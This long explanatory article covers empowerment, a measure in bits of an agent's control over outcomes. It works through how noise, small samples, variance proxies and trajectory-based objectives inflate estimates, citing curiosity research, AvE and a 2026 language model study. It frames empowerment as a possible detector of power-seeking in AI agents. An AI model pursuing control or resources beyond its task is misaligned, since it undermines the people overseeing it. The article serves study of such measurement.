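# False readings of empowerment: how noise, small samples and model error are mistaken for an agent's control

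## What empowerment measures and why noise should add nothing

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next. The agent can be an animal, a robot, a computer game character or a piece of software, as long as it has a set of possible actions and there is some later state of the world that those actions might affect. An agent whose actions make no difference has zero empowerment, and empowerment rises with the number of different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about.

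Empowerment comes from research on adaptive behaviour in animals and robots. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one general quantity behind the many different things that organisms strive for. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Their advice to an agent with no more specific goal was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

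More recently, researchers have applied empowerment to language model agents, which act over many steps through text, web pages or software tools. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns power-seeking, a tendency to choose actions because they bring more control or resources than the task needs. Empowerment measures control in bits, so it seems suited to detecting power-seeking, and a high value is easy to take for a warning sign.

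Empowerment can't be measured directly. It has to be estimated from a model of the world or a finite record of what the agent did, and the estimate can be well above the true value, often because of randomness. A world that keeps changing on its own can produce the same high estimate as a world the agent is steering. By definition this should never happen, because empowerment subtracts the uncertainty about outcomes that remains once the agent's actions are known.

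### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The definition rests on three quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something before anyone looks. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and 1,024 equally likely outcomes have 10, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Unequal odds lower the entropy, so a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

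Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. Start with the uncertainty about Y, then take away whatever uncertainty about Y remains, on average, once X is known. That remainder is the conditional entropy, H(Y | X), and so

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The mutual information between X and Y equals the entropy of Y if knowing X removes all uncertainty about Y, and it is zero if knowing X removes none.

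Channel capacity belongs to a situation where somebody controls X. A sender chooses an input, a receiver sees an output, and a fixed table of probabilities p(y | x) links the two. How much gets through depends partly on which inputs the sender uses and how often. The capacity is the mutual information when the sender mixes the inputs in the best possible way:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

Because of the maximum, the capacity depends on the table alone and not on anyone's habits.

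### The definition of empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the world as a channel of this kind. The agent is the sender, its action A is the input, and a later state S′ is the output. In a given present state s, empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

The 2005 formula leaves the agent's present state implicit. Later papers include it explicitly, among them *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) and *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012). Knowing the state can change the result. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the example of an agent on an endless grid that can move up, down, left or right. When the starting square is known, the four moves lead to four different squares,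 so the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If nothing is known about the starting square, the final position is equally uncertain whichever move the agent makes, and its empowerment is zero.

The choice of S′ matters as much. In the original work, S′ is what the agent's own sensors detect, so control that the agent cannot perceive doesn't count. Turning a page with the left or right hand gives one result if the sensors detect only which page is open, but two if the agent can also feel which hand is moving.

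In a world without randomness, the formula for empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. In the 2005 companion paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated this for an agent that can step to any of the four neighbouring squares or stay put. The agent can reach 5 squares in one step, which gives 2.32 bits, and 61 squares in five steps, which gives 5.93 bits. Over several steps, the "action" in the formula is the whole sequence of moves. When the agent is next to a box that it can push and perceive, its five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can control the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent can't sense the box, the figure returns to 5.93 bits.

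Empowerment depends on the outcomes an agent can bring about and perceive, not on how many actions it has. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has, as Klyubin and colleagues put it, no control over the world whatsoever.

### Why noise cancels

The first term inside the brackets, H(S′ | s), is the total variety of outcomes. The second, H(S′ | A, s), is the variety left over once the action is known. Uncontrollable noise is variation in outcomes whose distribution is the same whatever the agent does. It adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels in the subtraction.

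On a panel with four buttons, each button always lights its own lamp. If the agent presses all four equally often, the total variety in which lamp lights is 2 bits. Anyone who knows which button the agent pressed also knows which lamp is on, so no variety is left over, and the difference is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

Now suppose the lamps are replaced by a screen that shows one of 1,024 patterns at random after every press, all equally likely whichever button is pressed. The total variety rises to 10 bits, far more than before. But knowing the button doesn't help predict the pattern, so 10 bits of uncertainty remain, and the agent's empowerment over the screen is 10 − 10 = 0. It would be zero for any number of patterns; with a million equally likely ones, the calculation would be about 20 − 20.

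For the lamps and screen together, the calculation gives 12 − 10 = 2 bits, the same as for the lamps alone. The noise cancels in this way whenever the outcome has one part C that may depend on the action and another part N that is pure noise, unrelated to the action and to C. The total variety is then H(C) + H(N) and the leftover variety is H(C | A) + H(N), so H(N) drops out of the difference. This is why Salge and colleagues remark that one can leave out aspects of the world beyond the agent's influence without changing the result.

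Noise can also come between the agent and the thing it controls, which lowers empowerment. If a lamp's switch fails 10% of the time, the lamp stays off one time in ten when the switch is set to "on", and stays on one time in ten when it is set to "off". If the agent uses both settings equally often, the lamp is on half the time and the total variety in its state is 1 bit. Once the setting is known, the 90/10 odds leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

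A switch that works nine times out of ten provides less than 0.9 bits of empowerment because someone looking at the lamp can't tell which presses failed. If the switch failed half the time, the lamp would still match the switch's setting on half of all presses by chance. Scoring the switch by its success rate would then give it half a bit for controlling nothing, whereas the subtraction correctly gives zero.

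An agent can sometimes control whether noise occurs without controlling its outcome. Suppose the agent has two buttons, one that blanks the screen and one that sets it flickering at random through the 1,024 patterns (none of them blank). The distribution of outcomes now depends on the action. If the agent uses both buttons equally often, the total variety is 6 bits, of which 5 remain once the action is known, so the empowerment is 1 bit. That bit comes from the choice between blank and flickering, and the particular pattern that comes up adds nothing.

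This arithmetic uses the true probabilities. An estimator has only approximations, and if it gets the total variety of outcomes about right but underestimates the variety that remains once the action is known, its empowerment estimate will include some of the noise.

### Finding the maximum

The best mix of actions was obvious in the panel examples, but it often isn't, and using every action equally often can give a value far below the true empowerment. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. The agent can choose between two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. But if it picks among its actions evenly, it ends up in the first state 99 times out of 100, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits.

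When the probabilities are known, the standard way to find the best mix is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, lay out the steps. Start with some mix of actions, usually an even one, that gives every action at least a little weight. For each action, work out how far its outcomes stand apart from the outcomes of the current mix as a whole:

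d(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ]

The algorithm then multiplies each action's weight by 2 to the power d(a) and rescales the weights to sum to one. This shifts weight from redundant actions to those with distinctive results. It then recalculates d(a) under the new weights, and the weighted average of d(a) is the current estimate of the capacity. These steps repeat until the estimate stops changing.

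The hundred actions make a good test because the arithmetic is simple. Under the even mix, the odd action's outcome has a probability of 1/100, so that action's weight is multiplied by 100. The outcome of the other 99 actions has a probability of 99/100, so their weights are multiplied by 100/99, an increase of about 1%. After rescaling, the odd action has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest. This is the best mix, and it gives the capacity of 1 bit after a single round, though most channels take more rounds.

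The algorithm needs the full table of probabilities and treats it as exact. If the table is wrong, the algorithm correctly computes the capacity of the world the table describes instead of the agent's actual world. The table also grows quickly with the number of steps. With five possible moves at each step, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million sequences of ten. Nobody could write down the table for an agent browsing the web.

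### Effective empowerment

For language model agents, researchers therefore usually estimate effective empowerment instead, which is the mutual information between actions and later states under the agent's actual behaviour, without maximising over actions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses a version that takes the later state a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, and averages the result over the states the agent visits.

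For a given state and a given channel from action to outcome, effective empowerment can equal the capacity but never exceed it, and it can be much lower. An agent that always presses the first button on the four-lamp panel has an empowerment of 2 bits but an effective empowerment of zero, because its action never varies and so carries no information. If it instead chooses between two of the buttons with equal probability, its effective empowerment is 1 bit.

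Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure an agent's potential rather than its behaviour, so in their 2008 paper they suggested imagining the agent without its controller, leaving only the "empty shell" of the body to study. Effective empowerment puts the controller back, so the result depends on the agent's habits as well as its world. This is partly why it is attractive for judging a particular language model. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, the effective empowerment of their agents in a small grid world fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The agents' capacity was unchanged because the grid and its rules were the same, but they were making worse use of it.

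Those figures come from EELMA, a method that estimates the effective empowerment of language model agents from records of their interactions. It uses neural networks trained on the text of those records, because counting outcomes fails when the same state can be worded in many different ways.

### What a high number can mean

If an agent's empowerment is estimated at 2 bits, the agent may have real control over something that matters, such as four buttons that open four different doors.

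The buttons may instead select among four wordings of an error message. The true figure is still 2 bits, so an estimator that returns 2 bits is correct. This is trivial control, a real effect of actions on something unimportant. Bits count distinguishable outcomes regardless of their value, a limitation that was clear from the start. Klyubin and colleagues imagined an animal living in total darkness that can produce a flash of light and see it. They wrote that evolution towards higher empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was of any use. Song and colleagues found a similar case in a simulated customer-service job, where smaller models invented various invalid commands, received various error messages, and scored higher than a larger model.

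Inflation is the amount by which an estimate exceeds the true value of the quantity it is meant to estimate. If the buttons do nothing and the screen flickers at random, the true empowerment is 0, so an estimate of 2 bits is all inflation. The agent that only ever presses the first of its four buttons has an effective empowerment of 0, so an estimate of 0.5 bits is inflated by the full 0.5, even though it is far below the panel's capacity.

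It helps to distinguish inflation from trivial control because they have different remedies. More data or a better estimator can shrink inflation, but will only make the measurement of trivial control more precise. Someone still has to look at what the agent is controlling and decide whether it matters. A single reading can contain both.

Estimates can also be too low. For worlds without randomness, Salge and colleagues tried sampling some action sequences, counting the different outcomes, and taking the logarithm of the count. This misses any outcome that no sample reaches, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. With ten reachable outcomes, the true value is 3.32 bits. If 91% of sequences lead to one outcome and 1% to each of the others, their formula for the estimate gives only about 2.2 bits after 50 samples.

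Neural estimators can also give values that are too low. In a test where a web agent had to log in to a shop's administration pages, EELMA's average estimate for invalid login attempts was −0.094 bits. Song and colleagues attribute this to the approximation in their method. The true value cannot be negative, so the average was too low by at least 0.094 bits.

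## Varied outcomes mistaken for control

The empowerment formula takes the total variety of outcomes and subtracts the variety that remains once the action is known. The total is much easier to estimate, because it only requires a record of where the agent ended up. Estimating the remaining variety for each action takes far more observations, or a model of the world. Using the total alone as a rough guide to control works in a world without randomness, because the action settles the outcome and there is nothing to subtract. In a noisy world, the score includes all of the noise. The same shortcut is available for language model agents, and a later section looks at how it performed.

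Suppose an agent can either wait, which leaves a screen blank, or press a button, which brings up one of 1,000 images at random. The agent has 1 bit of control, as in the earlier example of the blank or flickering screen. But if it waits and presses equally often, the entropy of the outcome is 5.98 bits, so a score based on variety would put its control at nearly 6 bits.

Training an agent to increase the score can lower its effective empowerment. Outcomes are most varied when the agent presses 1,000 times out of 1,001, which makes the blank screen exactly as common as each image. The entropy is then 9.97 bits, but the effective empowerment has fallen to about 0.01 bits, because the agent almost always takes the same action.

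### Surprise, novelty and learning

Surprise and novelty can also be high in front of a random screen. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) complained in *Novelty or Surprise?* that researchers often use the two words interchangeably. Surprise is a mismatch between what someone expected and what happened, so it requires a prediction, whereas novelty requires a memory of what they have met before. A neighbour's face in a foreign airport is surprising but not novel. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human decision-making, calculates surprise from how unexpected the next state is, given the current state and the action, and novelty from how rarely that state has come up, regardless of what anyone expected.

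A common formula for surprise is −log₂ p(s′ | s, a), which is large when the predictor gave the outcome a low probability. If the predictor is perfect, the average surprise is H(S′ | A, s), the term that empowerment subtracts. So if the variety of outcomes is fixed, each extra bit of unavoidable surprise reduces control by one bit.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's model of the world, so it disappears once there is nothing left to learn. That happens with the random screen when the agent has learned that all the images are equally likely. It also happens with a lamp that the agent can switch on and off perfectly.

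The table gives values in bits for an agent that already has a perfect model and uses all its actions equally often.

| World | Outcome entropy | Average surprise | Information gain | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, each lighting its own lamp | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait, or press for one of 1,000 random images | 5.98 | 4.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Four buttons, any of which brings up one of 1,000 random images | 9.97 | 9.97 | 0 | 0 |

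The table has no column for novelty because novelty depends on how often the agent has already seen each image. Novelty wears off slowly when there are 1,000 images, and it never wears off when every press shows new static.

### The noisy TV

Researchers on artificial curiosity have long known that agents can mistake randomness for something worth pursuing. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. When rewards are rare, researchers often add one for curiosity, such as the error in the agent's prediction of what will happen next. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes how an agent rewarded for prediction errors is drawn to any local source of randomness, such as a television showing static or a coin flip. This is now called the noisy TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*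 (2021) traces both the problem and this kind of reward to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) turned the thought experiment into an actual test, because they had seen no sign of the problem in the video games they used. Their agents had to cross a nine-room maze with a reward only in the last room. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while those with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues point out that a better model would not solve this, because even a perfect one leaves an expected reward equal to the entropy of the transition.

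One of the two kinds of curiosity they tested has a filter meant to keep what the agent can affect and drop the rest, such as a TV that changes by itself. This kind of curiosity predicts only certain features of the next observation, which a neural network learns by working out which action the agent took from the observations before and after a step. But the agent in the maze has a remote control, so it does affect the screen. The filter can therefore keep the screen and let in a large amount of noise from its unpredictable pictures, even though the agent has only a little control over it.

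Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how much this can matter. They modified a standard problem about driving a car out of a valley, adding an action that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. Agents using the filtered kind of curiosity visited 91% of the regions of the state space in the ordinary version and 13% in the noisy one. Hou and colleagues propose rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error. With that reward, coverage fell only from 76.5% to 67%, though four of the six rival methods covered more than theirs when there was no noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) also rewards improvement. Its test world is a 30 × 30 grid in which half the squares show 200 fresh random black-or-white pixels on every visit, which amounts to 200 bits of entropy that no agent can learn to predict or control.

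These remedies stop an agent from wasting time on noise, but they still reward learning rather than control. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) points out that an agent can often control its environment without understanding much about it.

People are drawn to noise too. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), participants looked for cash prizes in a network of 61 linked images. At one point on the route, an action led to a random one of 50 other images. From each of those, one action led back to the route and two led to another random image. Participants kept going into this random region, and those with the most reason to hope for a bigger prize searched for just as long in the fifth round as in the second. A model driven by novelty explained the behaviour better than one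 driven by surprise or information gain.

Empowerment would have predicted a preference for the main route. At most points on that route, the three available actions lead to three different, predictable places, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of control over the next step. In the random region, the only effective choice is between going back and moving at random, which gives 1 bit. The participants were attracted to the random region, even though they had less immediate control there.

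### Variance in place of empowerment

Curiosity researchers don't present prediction error as a measure of control. *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), however, openly substitutes variety for empowerment. It trains an AI assistant to help a person without having to guess the person's goal, by rewarding the assistant for increasing what the person can do. The assistant's total reward is the ordinary task reward plus a weighted estimate of the person's empowerment.

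To estimate empowerment, the program simulates random action sequences from the current state, ten in the main experiment, and records the state in which each one ends. It then uses the variance of those final states in place of empowerment. This adapts the method of Salge and colleagues, who counted distinct final states, to continuous positions, where a count is uninformative because nearly every simulation ends in a slightly different state.

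There is no step that subtracts the variation left over once the action sequence is known. Du and colleagues say that the method relies on "homogeneous noise and high SNR", that is, a high signal-to-noise ratio. In other words, the noise should be equally strong in every state and weak compared with the effects of the actions. If the final position is the effect of the actions plus independent noise, the two variances add:

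Var(final position) = Var(effect of actions) + Var(noise)

Noise that is equal in every state raises every score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking, but unequal noise can reverse it. Suppose someone on a path can step exactly one metre left or right. The final positions are −1 and +1, the variance is 1, and the empowerment is 1 bit. If the same person is on ice, where their steps have no effect and the wind blows them three metres left or right at random, the variance is 9 and the empowerment is zero. An assistant rewarded for variance would get more reward by moving the person onto the ice.

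If the same wind also blew on the path, the possible positions there would be −4, −2, 2 and 4. Each position still shows which way the person stepped, so the empowerment is still 1 bit. The variance is now 10 on the path and 9 on the ice, so the ranking is correct again, but the gap is small enough that ten simulated runs could easily reverse it. The noise therefore has to be weak as well as even for variance to give a reliable ranking.

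Variance can mislead even without noise, because it measures how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many there are. Two positions ten metres apart have a variance of 25 and give an agent 1 bit of empowerment. Eight positions in a row, one metre apart, have a variance of 5.25 but give it 3 bits.

Du and colleagues had good reason to accept all this, because they wanted an assistant that could learn alongside a human player in real time, and the existing ways of estimating empowerment for continuous movement were too slow. They also checked the variance measure where they could. For a swinging pendulum, it correctly gave the upright position the highest score. In a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, an assistant using a more direct estimate of empowerment got the person to the goal in every trial. With the variance measure, the person reached the goal in 99% of trials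 in one layout and 100% in the other, but needed more steps (8.8 on average against 5.2 in the first layout). The failures happened when the assistant put a block on the goal.

The main test was a user study with *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft using three thrusters. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with a copilot trained on the variance bonus and 50 with one trained without it. The order was balanced, and the players did not know how the copilots differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without, a highly significant improvement. They also agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the lander higher with the bonus, at 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions. The weight on the bonus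 had to be small because a copilot trained with a large weight tended to override the player and hover.

The bonus helped people land. But the other copilot had no empowerment term, so the study can't show how closely variance follows empowerment, especially where noise varies from place to place. Du and colleagues list sensitivity to such noise among the method's limitations.

A later comparison was less favourable. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the paper that named effective empowerment, tested AvE on the block-moving task. With two blocks, AvE did about as well as the paper's own method, but with five or more it did worse than an assistant acting at random. In a cramped layout of the cooking game *Overcooked*, AvE scored about 5 and the random assistant scored 69. The paper's explanation is that the method doesn't scale to complicated environments. The noise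 problem could also explain the results, and the experiments don't separate the two.

### When the option includes the dice

Variance leaves out the subtraction. The second case keeps it but defines the agent's choice so broadly that there is nothing left to subtract. Gregor and colleagues wanted an agent to discover its own "options". An option is a way of behaving that ends at some point, such as "go to the far corner and stop". They proposed maximising the mutual information between the option, Ω, and the final state, F:

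I(Ω; F) = H(F) − H(F | Ω)

An option can respond to events along the way, whereas an action sequence in classical empowerment is fixed in advance. This makes a large difference in a noisy world. In one test, the agent crossed a 25 × 25 grid of four rooms while random pushes knocked it off course. With fixed sequences, it could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states (2.2 bits). When it could react to the pushes, it could reach the equivalent of 45.9 (5.5 bits). A definition limited to fixed sequences therefore understates the agent's control.

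The first algorithm gives the agent a list of numbered options. The agent draws one and follows it, and a neural network predicts its number from the final state. The reward is high when the prediction is confident and correct. If chance decides where the agent ends up, the predictions fail and the reward stays low, so this version handles noise correctly, but it was hard to train with neural networks. The second algorithm drops the list and treats the agent's successive actions as the option. At each step it rewards the agent according to how much knowing the final state makes the action easier to predict.

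This second reward also ignored noise in tests. In one, the agent saw a pair of handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, but the computer picked the image of each digit at random from a large collection. The 60,000² possible pairs of images could produce up to about 32 bits of outcome entropy. The algorithm's estimate was 6.6 bits, which matches the 100 pairs of digits the agent could choose between.

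Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, argued that this second reward is biased in random worlds, and that agents trained on it learn too little. Kwon defines the option as the whole trajectory, meaning every action and every state up to the end. With h for the history so far, the mutual information is then the average, over trajectories, of a sum with two terms for each step:

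log₂ [ p(a | h, F) / p(a | h) ] + log₂ [ p(s′ | h, a, F) / p(s′ | h, a) ]

The first term concerns the agent's action and the second concerns the world's response. Gregor and colleagues' reward includes only the first. Leaving out the second makes no difference in a predictable world, where it is always zero. It can be nonzero in a random world, so Kwon's revision trains extra models to estimate it and adds the estimate to the reward.

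The experiments support Kwon's complaint. In predictable worlds, the original and revised algorithms did equally well. In a grid with 35 rooms, where 30% of moves failed, only agents trained on the revised reward reached the distant rooms. When Kwon made one room worth 100 points and the others 1, agents trained on the original reward went to the closest room, while those trained on the revised one learned to head for the valuable room and to enter the nearest ordinary one if failed moves put the valuable room out of reach.

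The revised objective, however, is seriously flawed as a measure of control. A trajectory includes its final state, so H(F | Ω) is zero by definition, and the objective reduces to H(F), the entropy of the final state. Kwon derives this reduction and presents it as an advantage, because the agent has only one thing left to learn. But H(F | Ω) is the term that removes noise. Because the trajectory contains random changes in the world as well as the agent's choices, the objective counts the effects of both as the agent's control.

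An agent whose only action is to toss a fair coin, after which the episode ends, has zero classical empowerment because it has nothing to choose. The original reward is also zero, because the action has probability 1 whether or not the outcome is known. In the second term of the revised objective, the probability of heads is 1 for someone who knows that the final state is heads and 1/2 for someone who doesn't, and log₂ (1 / ½) = 1. The revised objective therefore gives the agent 1 bit of "empowerment" over a coin it can't influence. Kwon doesn't discuss this case, but the result follows directly from the equations.

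The same thing happens to a lesser degree in one of Kwon's own test worlds, a line on which each move goes the intended way 70% of the time and the opposite way otherwise. If an agent takes a single step and is equally likely to choose either move, the final state has an entropy of 1 bit, of which the action accounts for 0.12 bits and chance for 0.88. An agent that always chose "right" would still score 0.88 bits, even though its effective empowerment would be zero.

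Kwon's comparisons in random worlds measure empowerment by this entropy, so the revised algorithm's higher values reflect both better navigation and luck. The 35-room task is stronger evidence of skill because it scores the agent on points. To measure the control of an agent that reacts to events, the option should be the rule the agent follows, including its response to each possible accident, rather than the record of what happened. The coin-tosser has only one such rule, so its score under this measure is zero.

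## Small samples and chance coincidences

An estimate of empowerment can include the subtraction and still show control where there is only noise, because the probabilities usually have to be estimated from a record of what the agent did and what followed. The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, treats the observed frequencies of outcomes as their true probabilities. With few observations, actions that have no effect on the outcome appear to have different effects, because two samples of the same noise rarely have the same frequencies.

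Suppose a lamp comes on half the time regardless of which of two buttons someone presses, and someone presses each button once. Half the time the lamp does the same thing after both presses, and the estimated mutual information between button and lamp is zero. Otherwise it comes on after one button and stays off after the other, so the button predicts the lamp perfectly and the estimate is 1 bit. The average over many repetitions is half a bit. Underestimates can't offset this error, because the true value is zero and mutual information calculated from a table of frequencies is never negative.

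### How large the error is

The error comes from the entropies, because a small sample tends to look less varied than its source. Two tosses of a fair coin, for example, show the same face half the time, and the entropy calculated from the observed frequencies (the plug-in entropy) is then zero. With K possible outcomes and n observations, the plug-in entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits on average. The psychologist George Miller worked this out in 1955. Treves and Panzeri later calculated the resulting error in mutual information as a series in powers of 1/n in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*.

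Empowerment subtracts one such entropy from another. Suppose there are |A| useless actions, |S| possible outcomes and N observations, split evenly between the actions. The total uses all N observations, but the leftover has to come from each action separately, with only N/|A| observations apiece, so its shortfall is |A| times as large. The difference is therefore too high by about

|A|(|S| − 1)/(2N ln 2) − (|S| − 1)/(2N ln 2) = (|A| − 1)(|S| − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits

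Suppose an agent has four useless buttons, presses each one 50 times, and sees one of 16 equally likely messages after each press. The total uncertainty about the message is 4 bits, and the uncertainty left over once the button is known is also 4 bits. By the formula, estimates from the counts average about 3.95 bits for the total and 3.78 for the leftover, which gives 0.16 bits of false control. The exact average is 0.18 bits, and the formula falls short because it keeps only the largest term of the series.

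Neuroscientists have studied this error because they often want to know how many bits a neuron's response carries about a stimulus. The stimulus takes the place of the action, and the response takes the place of the outcome. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) simulated two neurons whose responses did not depend on the stimulus. Estimates made by counting still showed information in the responses, and showed more with 100 samples than with 1,000. Averaging over many subjects reduces random scatter but not this bias, because every subject's estimate tends to be too high. Effective empowerment is also an average, taken over states, so a long record doesn't help if it contains only a few observations of each state.

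A false reading can easily pass for a small real effect. In *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage*, Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha tested Mixminion, a program that forwards emails anonymously and is meant to hide the order in which they arrived. Three test messages could arrive in six orders and leave in six. After 1,000 runs, the estimated capacity from arrival order to departure order was 0.023 bits, well within the range the researchers calculated for zero leakage. The formula predicts about 0.018 bits for a program that leaks nothing. In a second test, they also recorded the size and number of data packets, which increased the number of outcomes from six to 436. For that test, the formula predicts about 0.16 bits from chance alone, even with ten times as many runs.

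In the extreme case, no outcome ever repeats. Suppose each of the 16 messages comes with a new serial number. After 200 presses there are 200 different messages, so the total variety is log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. Each button was followed by 50 of them, so the variety within each button is log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. The estimate is the difference, which is the full 2 bits. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, explain that if all the responses differ, each one identifies its stimulus, so the estimate equals the entropy of the stimuli. More presses don't help, because every press adds another new number.

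Where outcomes do repeat, better estimators need less data than counting. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014) prove in *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* that, for two variables with K possible values each, counting can need on the order of K² samples, while the best possible estimator needs on the order of K²/ln K. They also tried both methods in a program that works out how seven variables, each with 200 values, are linked. The program found all the links soon after the sample passed 5,000 when it used the better estimator, but failed completely until about 25,000 when it used counting.

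### What maximising adds

Classical empowerment searches for the best mix of actions, which gives chance differences more influence on the estimate. Suppose all hundred actions in Jung and colleagues' example are useless buttons, and a lamp comes on by itself after 1% of presses. If someone presses each button once, the lamp has a 63% chance of coming on at least once. With an even mix of actions, the plug-in estimate averages only 0.07 bits. But whenever the lamp has come on, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm moves half the weight to the button or buttons that preceded it and returns 1 bit. The average estimate is then 0.63 bits, although the true capacity is zero.

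The same thing happens with any channel, because capacity is a convex function of the table of probabilities linking actions to outcomes. For a fixed mix of actions, averaging two tables entry by entry gives a mutual information no higher than the average of the two original values. Capacity is the largest mutual information over all mixes, and the largest of several convex functions is also convex. Now let W be the true table and Ŵ an unbiased estimate of it, so that the errors in each entry average out to zero over many experiments. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions, gives

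E[C(Ŵ)] ≥ C(E[Ŵ]) = C(W)

The expected capacity of the estimated table is therefore at least the true capacity, even though the errors in the table average to zero.

Egger, Bitar and colleagues (2024), in *Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification*, use an equivalent definition of capacity that shows where the excess comes from:

C(W) = min over q of max over a of D(W_a ‖ q)

D is the same measure of distance as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, here between the outcomes of action a and a reference distribution q. The best q makes the largest of these distances as small as possible. The capacity therefore depends on the actions whose outcomes stand out most, and in a small sample those are often the actions whose outcomes were most skewed by chance. Egger and colleagues sample every action equally often and prove a margin of error for the resulting estimate. The margin has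 to cover the worst case, so for 200 presses on the four-button panel, at 95% confidence, it is wider than 2 bits, the most that four buttons could carry.

This bias could affect a comparison by Song and colleagues. They calculated the maximum possible empowerment in two text games by running Blahut–Arimoto on frequencies from sampled play, and found that language model agents fell further below the maximum as the games became more complex. A more complex game has more possible outcomes, so the same amount of sampling inflates the calculated maximum more. This could explain part of the widening gap, unless they sampled more play in the more complex games.

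### Rarely visited states

A plug-in estimator of empowerment has to divide its observations among the states. The next table covers a single state with the four useless buttons and 16 random messages, where the agent presses each button equally often.

| Presses in the state | False control by the formula (bits) | Exact average (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.12 | 1.82 |
| 20 | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
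| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The formula is useless in the first row, since four buttons can't carry more than 2 bits. Panzeri and Treves warn that the series becomes meaningless when data are very scarce. Even by the exact figures, four presses in an unfamiliar place give nearly the same reading as a perfectly working panel.

An agent can appear to have control over a place because the place is new to it. One agent might stay in a room and press each button 50 times, while another visits 50 such rooms and presses each button once in each. Both make 200 presses, and none of the buttons does anything. Averaged over the rooms, the empowerment estimated from counts is 0.18 bits for the first agent and 1.82 bits for the second. Searching the second agent's record for moments of high empowerment would therefore turn up places it had hardly seen.

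In *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022) found a close parallel in mice running along a track. Certain neurons fire mainly when the mouse is in a particular place, and a standard index measures how many bits each burst of activity carries about position. On average, each of these neurons was active in only about 27 brief time bins per session. One rarely active neuron with no significant preference for any place scored higher than a frequently active neuron with a clear preference. Across the recordings, the index fell as activity rose, even after the researchers scrambled the data to destroy any link with position.

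### When no description repeats

By contrast, a state that appears only once in the record gets an estimate of zero, however much control the agent had, because a single action and outcome show no variation. In text, this can happen even to a state the agent visits often. If the record describes the room with the four-lamp panel in new words before every press, a plug-in estimator treats each description as a separate state with one observation and estimates zero instead of 2 bits.

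New wording for every outcome raises the empowerment estimate. But if every starting state has new wording, the estimate is zero whether or not the outcomes are also reworded, because no starting state has two actions to compare.

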